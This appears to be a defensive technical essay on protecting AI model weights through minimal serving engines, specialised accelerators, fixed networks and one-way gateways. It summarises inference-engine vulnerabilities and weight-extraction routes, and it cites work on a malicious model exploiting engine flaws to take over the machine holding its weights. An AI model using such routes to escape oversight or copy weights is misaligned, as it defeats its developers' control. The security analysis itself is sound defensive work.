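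SGLang has had the most trouble. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, described more sockets that unpickled data from anyone, in the components for generating images and for running encoders on separate machines. SGLang's developers had also added a filter that stops pickles from calling any function on a list, but in July CERT/CC reported that the list was incomplete, so attackers could get around the filter. The developers had begun to switch to msgpack by then, but pickle was still on by default.

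A setting that turns pickle off may not be enough either. In October 2026, vuln.today listed a flaw in an optional image cache in vLLM that let customers run code even when the operator had forbidden insecure serialization, because the cache unpickled data with a different function.

The parts of a serving-only build still need to exchange messages, but they can use a fixed binary layout instead of pickle, because a request to the engine is a list of token numbers and a few settings.

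### Flaws in parts that a serving-only build could drop

The SGLang flaw most directly relevant to weight theft lets an attacker copy the model without running code on the server. According to CERT/CC's July notice, if an SGLang server has no access keys, a remote attacker can use two of its web addresses to make it broadcast the entire model's weights to other machines. A device meant to protect weights is safest without such a cloning command.

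vLLM can also load Python code from a model's repository, since new models often come with code of their own. Operators can refuse such code with a setting, but vuln.today lists three separate flaws in 2026 that made the setting ineffective. In one of them, which the US National Vulnerability Database records as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, two of vLLM's own files simply switched the permission back on. SGLang had a similar problem with chat templates: thenote.app's *VU#915947*, a repost of a CERT/CC notice, describes how a malicious model's template could run Python code on the server. A machine that serves one known model needs neither of these loaders, and leaving them out is more reliable than disabling them.

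vLLM's tool parser for the Qwen3-Coder models passed some tool arguments to Python's eval function, which runs text as code. According to *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, any authenticated user could run code on the server by getting the model to write it into a tool call. *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines* (Kane, 2026) considers how a malicious model might use flaws like this to take over the machine that holds its weights, by outputting a sequence of tokens whose meaning doesn't matter. A serving-only machine can return the tokens and leave the parsing to another computer.

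Image decoding is another function to move elsewhere. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message contained a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this cut the work of defeating address shuffling from 4 billion guesses to about eight. Attackers could then use a separate memory overflow to run code, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that they didn't need to log in. A later flaw involved a mislabeled file, like the fake GIF in FORCEDENTRY. vLLM chose its image decoder by the file's content rather than its label, so a file labeled PNG could contain EPS, a format whose files are programs in the PostScript language. vLLM passed EPS files to a PostScript interpreter on the server, and outdated versions of the interpreter ran commands. The discoverers demonstrated the attack in the image loader, but traced the route from a web request to the loader only by reading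 the source code.

Access checks have also failed. Until version 0.22.0, a flaw in the web software that vLLM runs on let people use the service without a key, according to NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* describes an authentication bypass in Triton Inference Server that might lead to code execution. It was one of eight Triton flaws in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026), and Action1's *CVE-2026-24214* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. A serving-only facility still has to check who its customers are, but it can do so on a machine that doesn't hold the weights.

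Software that moves the KV cache between machines is harder to judge. Operators often run prefill and decoding on different machines because prefill mostly needs computing power and decoding mostly needs fast memory. One vLLM component that moved the cache read a network address from the customer's request, so an attacker could have a request's cached data sent to a computer of their choice. The developers removed the component. LMCache, a separate program that stores KV caches, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach it over the network run code, and the flaw had no fix when The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) appeared.

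Avoiding Python doesn't solve this. llama.cpp, an engine in C and C++, has an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a request to copy data into an empty array bypassed the size check and overwrote other memory. A serving-only build can omit a separate cache service, with some loss of efficiency, but it still needs traffic between accelerators because a frontier model doesn't fit on one. The operator can fix in advance which machines communicate and in what format, so that no request contains a network address.

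### Flaws in parts that have to stay

Some mistakes were in the central calculation. For example, vLLM lets customers list the numbers of tokens that should end the answer. Versions 0.20.1 to 0.28 accepted any whole number and used it as a position in the table of scores. A number outside the vocabulary could crash the engine and, in a newer version of the code that runs the model, could also overwrite data elsewhere in GPU memory. Every language model needs stop tokens, so the engine has to check each number against the size of the vocabulary.

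Even this comparison is easy to get wrong. Token numbers start at zero, so the highest valid number is one less than the vocabulary's size. Until version 0.32.0, vLLM allowed numbers up to the size itself, which let through one invalid number that crashed the engine with some models.

vLLM has also gained a second entrance in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Several flaws arose because the Rust entrance lacked checks that the Python one had, and a single request with an invalid token number could shut down the engine. A serving-only build would do better with one entrance and one set of checks.

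Images can still do harm after the decoders are moved out. In one family of text-recognition models, an ordinary picture that was half black and half white stopped the server. Its pixel values added up to exactly zero after a standard adjustment, so the code treated the image as missing.

These flaws were in short pieces of code with simple requirements. A requirement such as "every token number must be smaller than the vocabulary size" is easy to write as a formal specification, so this code is a good place to start formal verification.

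### What can move to other machines

Tool use is the easiest function to separate, because in most systems it is already separate. As Kane notes, agents often act on one computer while another computer with GPUs computes the model's responses. When the model calls a program, the engine only outputs tokens. The agent's computer runs the program and sends the result back in a new prompt. The extra network trip is short compared with the time most tools take. The engine should keep the KV cache while the tool runs, even though the cache for a long conversation may occupy tens of gigabytes, because recomputing the whole conversation after every tool call would be much slower.

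The software that handles user accounts and billing doesn't need access to the weights. A gateway machine between the customers and the engine can check access keys and count the tokens in each direction. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work in a similar way for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host computer can't read. The application's developer runs the gateway, authorization and prompt handling, but receives no model keys or unencrypted weights. NVIDIA warns that this doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, so the separation helps only if that code is sound.

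The engine does need one piece of account information, a value called a salt. Requests from different customers can share cached results, and vLLM uses the salt to limit that sharing. In October 2026, vuln.today listed a flaw that let a user supply a salt matching someone else's and reuse part of that person's cache, so the gateway should assign the salt itself.

Safety filters that read text can run on separate accelerators from the model. A prompt filter can run while the engine starts processing the prompt, as long as the gateway holds back the answer until the filter finishes. An output filter delays the answer because it needs some text to check. If it checks 25 tokens at a time and the model generates 50 per second, the customer waits half a second longer for the first words. A filter that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, has to run beside the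 weights. A simple one may add only one multiplication per token, which is also a fixed calculation.

Handling templates, tokenizing and media decoding on an outside machine adds one trip per request, which takes well under a millisecond within a building. Images take up more space once decoded, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 3 megabytes. If customers can choose a phrase that ends the answer, the outside machine has to detect it and signal the engine to stop. By then the engine may have calculated a token or two too many.

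Output grammars are more awkward because they affect every token. An outside machine could send the engine a list of permitted tokens before the engine picks each token. At one bit per token, the list for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 16 kilobytes. Sending it would add little to the 20 milliseconds that each token takes at 50 tokens per second, but one slow grammar machine could delay every request in the same step. The outside machine could instead send the grammar's whole state machine in advance as a table, but the engine would then have to follow a table that a customer has influenced and check every entry it uses. A provider that wants neither option could offer a few fixed formats, or check the answer afterwards and ask the model to try again if the format is wrong.

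Kane would also move sampling off the GPU machine, which would output only the scores. A second machine would choose the token and parse the answer. This removes more code from the machine with the weights. But at two bytes per score, the GPU machine would send out 256 kilobytes for every token instead of a four-byte token number, and the scores reveal much more about the weights. Sampling is a short calculation, so it is probably better to keep it on the GPU machine and move only the parsing.

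An attacker who takes over the outside machines can read customers' conversations and use the model without its filters. This breach is serious, but it does not give the attacker a command that copies the weights.

### Fine-tuning and research access

Customers who want to adapt a model usually send training examples, and the provider trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Training requires the full model and code that serving doesn't need, including a backward pass to calculate how each adapter weight should change and an optimizer to change it.

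The serving engine also has to load the finished adapter. In SGLang, the function that loads adapters accepted pickles, and attackers could use it to get around the incomplete list of forbidden functions. An adapter consists only of numbers, so a fixed layout would be enough for it too.

Fine-tuning works reasonably well with a small set of fixed operations. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, takes this approach. Users run their training program on their own computers and call a few operations on the service, such as calculating gradients, updating the adapter and sampling. None of their code runs on the machines with the weights. They can choose the data and much of the training method, but if they need an operation the service doesn't offer, they have to wait for the company to add it.

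Researchers who study a model's internals want to read and change its activations while the model runs. The Python library nnsight lets them submit these interventions to a remote machine. It converts the user's code into a graph of permitted operations before running it, and its engineers reportedly think these operations are too simple to leave much room for malicious code. But the graph is still a program, and the machine with the weights has to interpret it. The permitted operations also must not return weights, even one at a time.

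SGLang has an option that lets users supply Python code to change the scores during sampling. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) points out that the server loads this code without checking it, so anyone who can reach the server can run any code they like. Only removing the option would make SGLang suitable for a serving-only machine.

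Research access also requires sending out a lot of data. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, a complete record of the activations takes 1.3 megabytes per token. A serving-only facility could support a few fixed measurements, but open-ended research needs other machines.

### What has to stay beside the weights

The code specific to serving a model can be short. Neutree's *Understanding LLM Inference Engines* describes Nano-vLLM, a working engine in about 1,200 lines of Python. Nano-vLLM depends on Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's GPU software, so its trusted computing base still contains millions of lines. But its own 1,200 lines are few enough to rewrite in a language suited to formal proof.

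For a text model without fine-tuning, the machines that hold the weights have to do the following:

- load the weights at startup, through a trusted loader;
- receive each request in a fixed binary layout and check that every token number, length and setting is within its limits;
- schedule the requests, and assign, share and clear the blocks of the KV cache;
- run the model's layers with kernels compiled in advance;
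- exchange intermediate results with the other accelerators that hold parts of the model;
- choose each token from the scores, using a few numeric settings and random numbers;
- stop at an end token, at the length limit or when the gateway cancels the request;
- send out the request's number and the chosen token, along with fixed error codes and a count of waiting requests.

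## Accelerators that can run only a model

Even a minimal serving engine needs accelerators to run the model's layers, and most accelerators are programmable. Whoever controls the host, the computer that an accelerator plugs into, can normally load other kernels onto it. Some chips are less flexible, and the least flexible have one model's weights built into their circuits. These come close to reading (c) above, hardware that can't compute anything but the model.

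| Kind of accelerator | Who supplies the program | What the host does | Control code on the chip | How the host might get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or similar chip | The host, as it goes along | Loads weights and kernels, orders each operation | Firmware, sometimes a whole operating system | An ordinary copy command |
| Chip with a compiled schedule | A compiler, in advance | Loads weights and schedule, sends inputs | Less, since the order of steps is fixed | A different schedule, or direct access to the chip's memory |
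| Chip for one family of models | Mostly the chip's designer | Loads weights and settings, sends inputs | Varies with the design | Direct access to memory, unless the designer leaves it out |
| Chip with one model built in | The chip's designer | Sends inputs, and in some designs does part of the calculation | A small controller | No copy command, but intermediate results can reveal weights |

### Programmable chips and their control processors

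Huawei's Ascend 910A, a datacenter accelerator, shows how much code a programmable chip runs. According to *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), it has 32 cores for neural networks, four general-purpose ARM cores, and a separate control processor that starts a small Linux system and runs the chip's firmware. The scheduler that hands out work is partly hardware and partly firmware on another general-purpose core.

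The host controls what the computing cores do. It copies the weights into the accelerator's memory, together with a small program for each operation, and then writes a list of tasks. Each task gives the locations of a program, its data and some working space. To multiply two matrices, the host lists three tasks: copy the matrices in, multiply them, and copy the result back.

The copy command can also copy weights, so an attacker who controls the host can add a task that copies them out without exploiting any flaw in the accelerator. GPUs work in broadly the same way, and NVIDIA's recent ones also have a control processor with its own firmware. Approving a fixed set of kernels is not enough to protect the weights, because copying is a basic function of the accelerator and needs no kernel. The owner also has to control the task list and which memory the host can reach.

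### Schedules fixed in advance

Groq's Language Processing Unit (LPU) keeps the weights in fast on-chip memory, and a compiler schedules each step in advance. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and launched a Groq 3 LPU in March 2026.

A fixed schedule gives an attacker little opportunity for code reuse, because there are no return addresses to overwrite. An attacker can still do some harm through data that the program uses to calculate a memory address, such as the address of a KV cache block. The larger weakness is that the chip will run any schedule it receives, including one that sends the weights to the host.

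One way to close this gap is to remove the host from the loading process. Dhar and colleagues describe an earlier design for Graphcore's accelerators in which a compiler in a clean room turns the model into an encrypted and authenticated program that the accelerator accepts directly. They object that the design needs significant hardware changes and rules out interactive use, where engineers send one operation at a time. A serving-only datacenter doesn't need interactive use, so only the objection about hardware changes matters much there.

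Etched's Sohu chip is more specialized. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as building the data flow of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, into the hardware. The operator can still load new weights, which makes the chip much more practical than one with a model built in. But the weights therefore sit in memory that some circuit can access, and limiting what the chip can calculate doesn't by itself control who can read that memory.

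### The Immutable Tensor Architecture

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes turning a model's weights into circuitry. The proposed chip, intended for consumer devices, has no program counter and fetches no instructions, so an attacker cannot give it a program.

An ordinary multiplier has to work for any two numbers, but a much simpler circuit is enough if one of them never changes. To multiply a number by 0.375, for example, the chip can add a quarter of the number to an eighth of it. Dividing by four or eight in binary only shifts the digits, which takes wires but no logic, so the multiplication needs just one adder. Li estimates that this takes 16 gates, compared with 250 for a general multiplier. The design also drops weights close to zero, which Li estimates are 15–25% of the weights in a typical compressed model.

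All the model's layers exist side by side on the chip. They do two kinds of work: the feed-forward calculation, which accounts for most of the arithmetic, and the projections that produce queries, keys and values. The chip has no memory for anything that changes. The host therefore has to do the rest:

- turn the text into tokens and the tokens into vectors;
- store the KV cache;
- calculate attention, the step that combines the current token with earlier ones;
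- pick the next token from the scores.

The chip and the host exchange data in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, Meta's model with 7 billion weights, the chip sends the host 16 kilobytes of keys and values per layer and gets 8 kilobytes back. With 32 layers and 64 kilobytes of final scores, the total by Li's count is 832 kilobytes per token. That count seems to leave out the queries, which the host also needs for attention and which would add 8 kilobytes per layer.

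This traffic is a serious weakness if an attacker controls the host. The first layer receives a vector of 4,096 numbers from the host, multiplies it by a weight matrix, and returns the result as the keys. If the attacker sends a vector with a single 1 and the rest zeros, they get back one row of that matrix. In principle, 4,096 such vectors reveal all of the first layer's key and value weights, about 34 million numbers. Later layers are harder to recover because there is a nonlinear calculation between the host's input and the output it receives, but the attacker can try as many inputs as they like. The host also holds the table that turns tokens into vectors, which is part of the weights. Li's security analysis covers software copying, imaging the chip and measuring its power use, but not this attack.

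Liu and colleagues' design for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 120B avoids the problem. Its 16 chips calculate attention, keep the KV cache and pick the token themselves. Like the minimal serving engine described earlier, they take in a token number and return another. The control unit takes up 0.02 square millimeters of each 827-square-millimeter chip. The team had completed a detailed layout but had not manufactured the chips.

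Nobody had manufactured Li's chip either. The main figures, including a 50-fold saving in energy per operation, come from a Python program that estimates area and power. Li did test two small circuits on an FPGA, a chip with logic that can be rewired. In one test, 64 fixed multipliers took 788 logic cells instead of 1,425, a 1.8-fold saving. The theoretical estimate was 4.85-fold. In the other test, of a complete small network, the hard-wired version needed 15 times as many logic cells as the conventional one and didn't fit on the FPGA. Presumably this was because the conventional version could reuse its multipliers, while the hard-wired one needed separate circuitry for each weight.

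The size estimates are the least convincing part. Li estimates that 7 billion weights would fill 3,680 square millimeters, or 7,885 with more cautious assumptions about wiring. The lower figure works out to about half a square micrometer per weight, roughly the area of one simple gate in the 28-nanometer process the design would use, but Li elsewhere counts 243 gates for each multiplication. Liu and colleagues assume that a straightforward hard-wired weight takes more than 200 transistors, and at that rate 7 billion weights would fill about 10,000 square millimeters even in a far denser 5-nanometer process.

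### Taalas's hard-wired chip

But the Toronto company Taalas has built a much denser circuit, the HC1, which it describes as a technology demonstrator. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user. It measures 815 square millimeters and has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion weights.

Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. The chip stores the model's weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's layers. Ordinary rewritable memory beside it holds the KV cache and adapters. Ten cards fit into a server with two standard x86 processors. Taalas changes only two of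 the chip's metal layers to build in another model.

To reach this speed, Taalas compressed most of the model to a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next generation will use a standard four-bit format. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months.

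An 8-billion-weight model is far from the frontier. The next generation of chips should hold 20 billion weights each, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 of them. Taalas planned to have a frontier model running on a set of these chips by the winter of 2026. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with AMD's GPUs. The purchase closed in November and was worth about $2.9 billion, including conditional payments, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

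Taalas promotes its chip for speed and cost rather than security, and keeps the internal design secret, so outsiders can't check which control processors it contains or what the host can read. Test circuits are a particular concern because manufacturers often include them to read a chip's memory and find faults. If such a circuit can read the ROM, an attacker could use it to copy the weights, so the owner would have to disable it permanently. The adapters can't reveal the weights directly, but an attacker who controls the host might load one that undoes the model's safety training.

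### Reading the weights from a stolen chip

Building the weights into a chip largely stops theft by software, provided that the chip returns only tokens and has no working test circuit. But it makes physical theft more attractive, because a hard-wired chip keeps the weights for as long as it exists, while a GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A thief can take the chip from a server, a delivery van or a scrap bin.

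The thief would then remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li estimates that this takes three to six months for a 28-nanometer chip and costs more than $50,000. The true cost is probably much higher, since Li also says the equipment rents for $5,000 to $10,000 a day. At those rates, three to six months of continuous use would cost $450,000 to $1.8 million. Even that is well within the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading cyber power. Designs that confine the differences between models to a few chip layers may make the thief's job easier, because only those layers need careful imaging.

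Li also warns that an attacker might recover the weights by measuring the chip's power use, since fixed weights produce the same patterns repeatedly. Countermeasures would add 10–20% to the chip's area and power use.

A large model is split across several chips, so a thief needs one of each kind. A trillion-weight model on 50 chips is harder to steal this way than a small model on one chip, but five of Taalas's ten-card servers would contain a full set.

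An attacker could also steal the weights without touching a finished chip. The factory needs the pattern of every layer of the chip, so the files it receives contain the whole model. TSMC makes Taalas's chips in Taiwan. An AI company that had such chips made would have to trust the chip designer, the makers of the photomasks (the stencils for printing the layers) and the factory with a copy of its weights, which it can keep from all three if it uses programmable hardware.

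### Replacing the hardware with every model

Companies often replace their models within months. Li notes that Meta released Llama 3.1 three months after Llama 3. Liu and colleagues give enough figures for their GPT-oss 120B design to work out what this would mean for hard-wired chips.

They put the initial cost of a rack of these systems at about $186 million, including $184 million to develop and produce the first chips. Changing only the weights costs another $44.3 million, because most of the photomasks stay the same. Suppose the company releases a new model every four months. Over three years it needs the first set of chips and eight replacements:

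$186 million + 8 × $44.3 million ≈ $540 million

Liu and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost $530 million over the same period. At this pace, the hard-wired rack no longer costs less in total, although by their figures it still produces over four times as many tokens. The GPU estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes each GPU produces 45 tokens per second, and a GPU serving many customers at once normally produces far more.

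The cheaper replacement also works only if the new model has the same layout as the old one. If engineers change the number or size of the layers, they need a new chip design. Nine new designs at $184 million each would cost about $1.7 billion.

Chips for larger models cost more. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first chips for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, would cost $462 million. If replacing the weights costs the same fraction of the initial cost as it does for GPT-oss, chips for each new version would cost about $110 million. Taalas's vice president of products was far more optimistic, telling The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customized chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million, which a large AI company could easily afford three times a year.

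The delay may be harder to accept than the cost. If the chips take two months to produce and each model remains the company's best for four, a company that waits for the chips releases every model two months late. If it instead releases each model immediately on GPUs, the model spends the first two of those four months on hardware from which software can copy it, and a thief would attack then.

A company that runs 1,000 copies of a 50-chip model would have to install 50,000 chips every four months. Old chips could continue to serve customers who prefer the old model, but the company would eventually have to destroy every one because each contains part of the weights. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a model, the company can't correct the built-in weights. It would have to add an adapter, use outside filters or withdraw the model.

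### Accelerators that decrypt the weights internally

A less drastic approach keeps the weights in rewritable memory but gives the host no way to read them. The owner encrypts the weights before sending them, and only the accelerator can decrypt them.

Dhar and colleagues built such a system, ASCEND-CC, on a real Ascend 910A by changing its firmware. It works in this order:

1. The accelerator starts up with firmware signed by its manufacturer, and uses attestation to prove it.
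2. The host passes along the encrypted model, which it can't read.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it will use.
4. It decrypts the model and checks the programs and the task list, so that the host can't slip in a task that copies the weights out.
5. It runs the model, encrypts the result and only then lets the host reach the memory that holds the result.

The protection slowed inference by less than 1% in the reported tests on models of up to 13 billion weights. It needed no change to the hardware or PyTorch, so an owner could plausibly add something similar to existing accelerators and replace a model by sending a new encrypted file.

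The main drawback is that the owner still has to trust a lot of code. The copy command still exists, and only the firmware's settings keep the host from using it on the weights. A flaw in the control processor's Linux system could undo those settings. Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels, such as power measurements, from the attacks they consider. *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), a technical disclosure, describes a design for accelerators outside datacenters that combines internal decryption with locked memory and also requires trust in the chip's firmware.

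A specialized instruction set could reduce this dependence. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network accelerator that is designed to keep the weights confidential even if the host sends it hostile instructions, though the host can presumably still make it calculate nonsense. An FPGA prototype ran about 3% slower than without the protection. For a serving-only datacenter, this design is probably a better starting point than a hard-wired chip, because the owner can replace the model without replacing the hardware, and the chip holds no readable weights when it has no power.

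An accelerator with no command for reading weights can still leak them if it has a command that runs a single layer on a vector of the user's choice and returns the result. Someone could use that command to recover a weight matrix row by row, as with Li's chip. The smallest safe command is therefore a pass through the whole model, from token numbers to a chosen token. A frontier model needs many accelerators for one such pass, so they have to send each other the results of individual layers, and the host must not be able to read or replace those messages.

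## Networks inside and at the edge of the datacenter

### Why a model needs a network

A frontier model doesn't fit into one accelerator's memory, so engineers split it across many, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. In tensor parallelism, one of the two main ways to split a model, each accelerator holds a slice of a layer's weight matrices and calculates a partial result. The accelerators then add up their partial results so that each has the complete one.

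Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, of which it uses eight for each token. If engineers spread it over 64 accelerators, each holds four experts per layer. An accelerator working on a token sends the token's data to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts, which send back their results. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, cite a setup with 96 GPUs in which communication took up to 59% of the running time.

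This traffic can leak information even when it is encrypted. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes messages whose sizes and destinations depend on the router's choices, which depend on the customers' text. An observer who sees only the sizes might therefore learn a little about the text or the router. Padding all messages to the same size would prevent this. The padding may add little traffic on a busy system, since Choi and colleagues treat the messages as roughly equal in size once enough requests run together.

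Links between accelerators can also leak information through timing. *NVBleed* (2025) shows that a program can identify another running application by measuring delays and reading activity counters on NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. The experiments used older generations of NVLink. The attacker has to run their own code on a connected machine, so allowing only a fixed set of programs to run is already a good defense.

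### Forwarding circuits and the computers that configure them

Most network devices combine fixed circuits that move data, called the data plane, with software that configures those circuits, called the control plane.

| Device | What the circuits do | What configures them |
|---|---|---|
| Link between accelerators | Carry data from one chip's memory to another's | The accelerators' firmware and the host's drivers |
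| Network card | Divide data into packets and write arriving packets into memory | The card's firmware and the host's driver |
| Data-processing unit (DPU) | The same, plus encryption and filtering | A separate computer on the card, usually with Linux |
| Switch | Look up each packet's destination and send it out through the right port | An operating system on the switch, or management software elsewhere |

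A switch's forwarding circuits are close to what a serving-only design needs. Its control plane is the greater risk because it is often a general-purpose computer. An attacker who takes over the switch's operating system can typically make the circuits copy traffic to another port. That traffic can include intermediate results, which can reveal weights, as with Li's hard-wired chip. If the accelerators encrypt everything they send each other, a compromised switch could still interrupt the service or watch message sizes, but it could not read the results.

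DPUs contain the most software. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes NVIDIA's BlueField as an Arm computer that shares a package with a network card and has its own processor cores, memory, Linux system and management port. In its default mode, anyone with administrator rights on the host can reach the Arm cores through a private link and install a new operating system on them. Reinstalling the host's software doesn't remove whatever an intruder has left on the DPU. A stricter mode closes the private link, but Nanos and colleagues tested a handful of providers and found the link open on at least one host.

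Cloud companies use DPUs largely to isolate customers who share a network. A datacenter that serves one company's model has much less need for this, so it could probably use simpler network cards, which still have firmware but don't need to run Linux.

Separation between groups of machines also depends on settings. InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, uses partition keys to determine which machines can communicate. Nanos and colleagues found gaps in this separation at two providers without using special tools. At one, they could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers', because the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. At the other, the test machines belonged to both a private partition and the default one, which contained every machine.

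### Fixing routes and membership

A serving-only datacenter doesn't need to discover new machines or paths, so its builders could decide each machine's group, address and routes in advance.

OpenAI and Microsoft already use static routing in their largest training clusters, though they adopted it for reliability. Switches normally exchange messages about which paths work and update their tables. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes turning this off. The sending network card instead writes the whole path into the packet's address as a list of switch numbers. Each switch checks for its own number, removes it by shifting the address 16 bits, and looks up the next number in a table. Engineers set this table when they first configure the switch and never change it, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large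 scale AI training* (2026).

The switches can't route around a broken link, so the network card spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using any path that loses a packet. Araujo and colleagues report that failures between switches barely affected training, even at several per minute. Failures in the links to a GPU's network card had more effect. When a faulty optical part on a switch repeatedly cut four of these links, a job on 50,000 GPUs ran about 25% slower for a minute and then recovered. If the optical part on the network card fails, the card loses all its links and the connections break.

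This design removes a complicated program from the switches but moves the choice of path to the network cards. IETF's *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, describes the same arrangement, in which the cards choose the path and the switches only forward traffic. The switches also keep their operating systems, which can still rewrite the tables. To make the routes permanent, a manufacturer would have to put the tables in write-once memory.

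Builders can also leave out most of the switches. In a three-dimensional torus, which Google uses for its accelerators, each accelerator connects directly to six neighbors. In a full mesh, each connects directly to every other accelerator along each of the three dimensions. Choi and colleagues calculate that these layouts deliver 20.6–56.2% more throughput for the same money than networks built around switches. Their performance model differed from measured communication times by about 8–11% on average. Very large versions still contain some switches, which only hold fixed connections in place. In a torus, data often has to pass through other accelerators, so a failed accelerator also blocks routes between the rest.

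Fixing which accelerators belong to a group makes a broken one more disruptive. All the accelerators in a group have to finish each exchange before any can continue. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, notes that even a badly balanced load on one of them stalls the whole group. When an accelerator dies, the group also loses the share of the weights it held. If nobody can add a replacement by command, the group has to stop until a technician repairs the broken accelerator.

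The capacity lost to failures seems tolerable for small groups. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates from Meta's training records that an unexpected failure occurs about once in 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a group of 64 accelerators fails about once every 33 days. If each repair takes a day, the owner loses about 3% of the group's capacity. A single fixed group of 6,400 accelerators would fail about three times a day and hardly ever run, so it makes sense to build many small, separate groups and keep a few spares.

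### A gateway with one message format

The network at the edge, which carries requests in and answers out, needs far less capacity than the one inside. Choi and colleagues put the speed of a current GPU's links to nearby GPUs at 450 gigabytes per second. If the same GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, its answers take up only 8 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token. The owner can therefore use very strict devices at the edge.

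One proposal for limiting uploads from datacenters is to give the inference machines no internet connection. They would connect only to a local network, which a single, extremely basic device would link to the outside. This gateway could be an FPGA with no operating system, and it would offer only a few operations, such as inference and perhaps fine-tuning.

The outside computers that handle accounts and tokenizing would send the gateway each request in a fixed binary layout. The gateway could process it like this:

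1. Read the length and reject the request if it is over the limit.
2. Check that every token number is within the vocabulary and every setting is within its range.
3. Write the accepted values into a new message and discard everything else.
4. Send this message over the only link that leads to the engine.

The gateway has no login, command shell or driver for an attacker to use. If engineers build the checks directly as circuits, the attacker also has no instructions to rearrange in a code-reuse attack. A device this small is a good candidate for formal verification. But an FPGA loads its circuit layout from memory, so the owner has to lock that memory to prevent an attacker from loading a different circuit.

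The gateway could limit outgoing traffic to an eight-byte request number and a four-byte token number for each token, plus the few status codes that the engine needs. Commercial services often send each token separately in about 200 bytes of JSON, according to Cankaya and colleagues. At that size, 100,000 GPUs running at full speed would send 40 gigabytes per second. The 12-byte format would reduce this to 2.4 gigabytes per second, which fits on one 100-gigabit link. The outside computers can add the JSON afterward.

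The gateway can't determine what a valid message will make the receiving machine do. If an attacker has tampered with an inference machine before delivery, an unusual sequence of permitted tokens could activate a hidden function, and the machine could encode its reply in the tokens of an answer. A fixed message format protects intact machines from malformed input, but it doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

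### One-way links in both directions

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical optical version, one end has a light source but no receiver, and the other has a receiver but no light source, so no command can reverse the link.

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, distinguish this from a two-way connection on which software blocks outgoing traffic. That block works only while the software is correct and nobody changes its settings. They propose an AI terminal that receives data through a one-way channel and has no network connection for sending data back, and they have applied for a patent on parts of the design. They acknowledge that harmful input can still arrive through the channel and exploit a flaw in the program that decodes it, so they would check a digital signature on all data before decoding it. In a public service,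 a signature can prove that a request came through the company's own front-end computers, but not that the prompt is harmless, because the customer wrote it.

A diode also prevents the receiver from reporting lost data. Most network protocols, including the one in OpenAI's training clusters, depend on such reports. Without them, the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything twice, and must never send faster than the receiver can read. This is manageable on a short, dedicated cable with little traffic, but awkward between accelerators that exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second.

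Unlike a terminal such as Srinivasan and Vasu's, which can show its answers to a person in the room, a datacenter has to send answers back to its customers. It therefore needs one diode for requests and another for answers. The engine can also send a count of waiting requests over the answer path, so that the front-end computers can slow down when too many are waiting.

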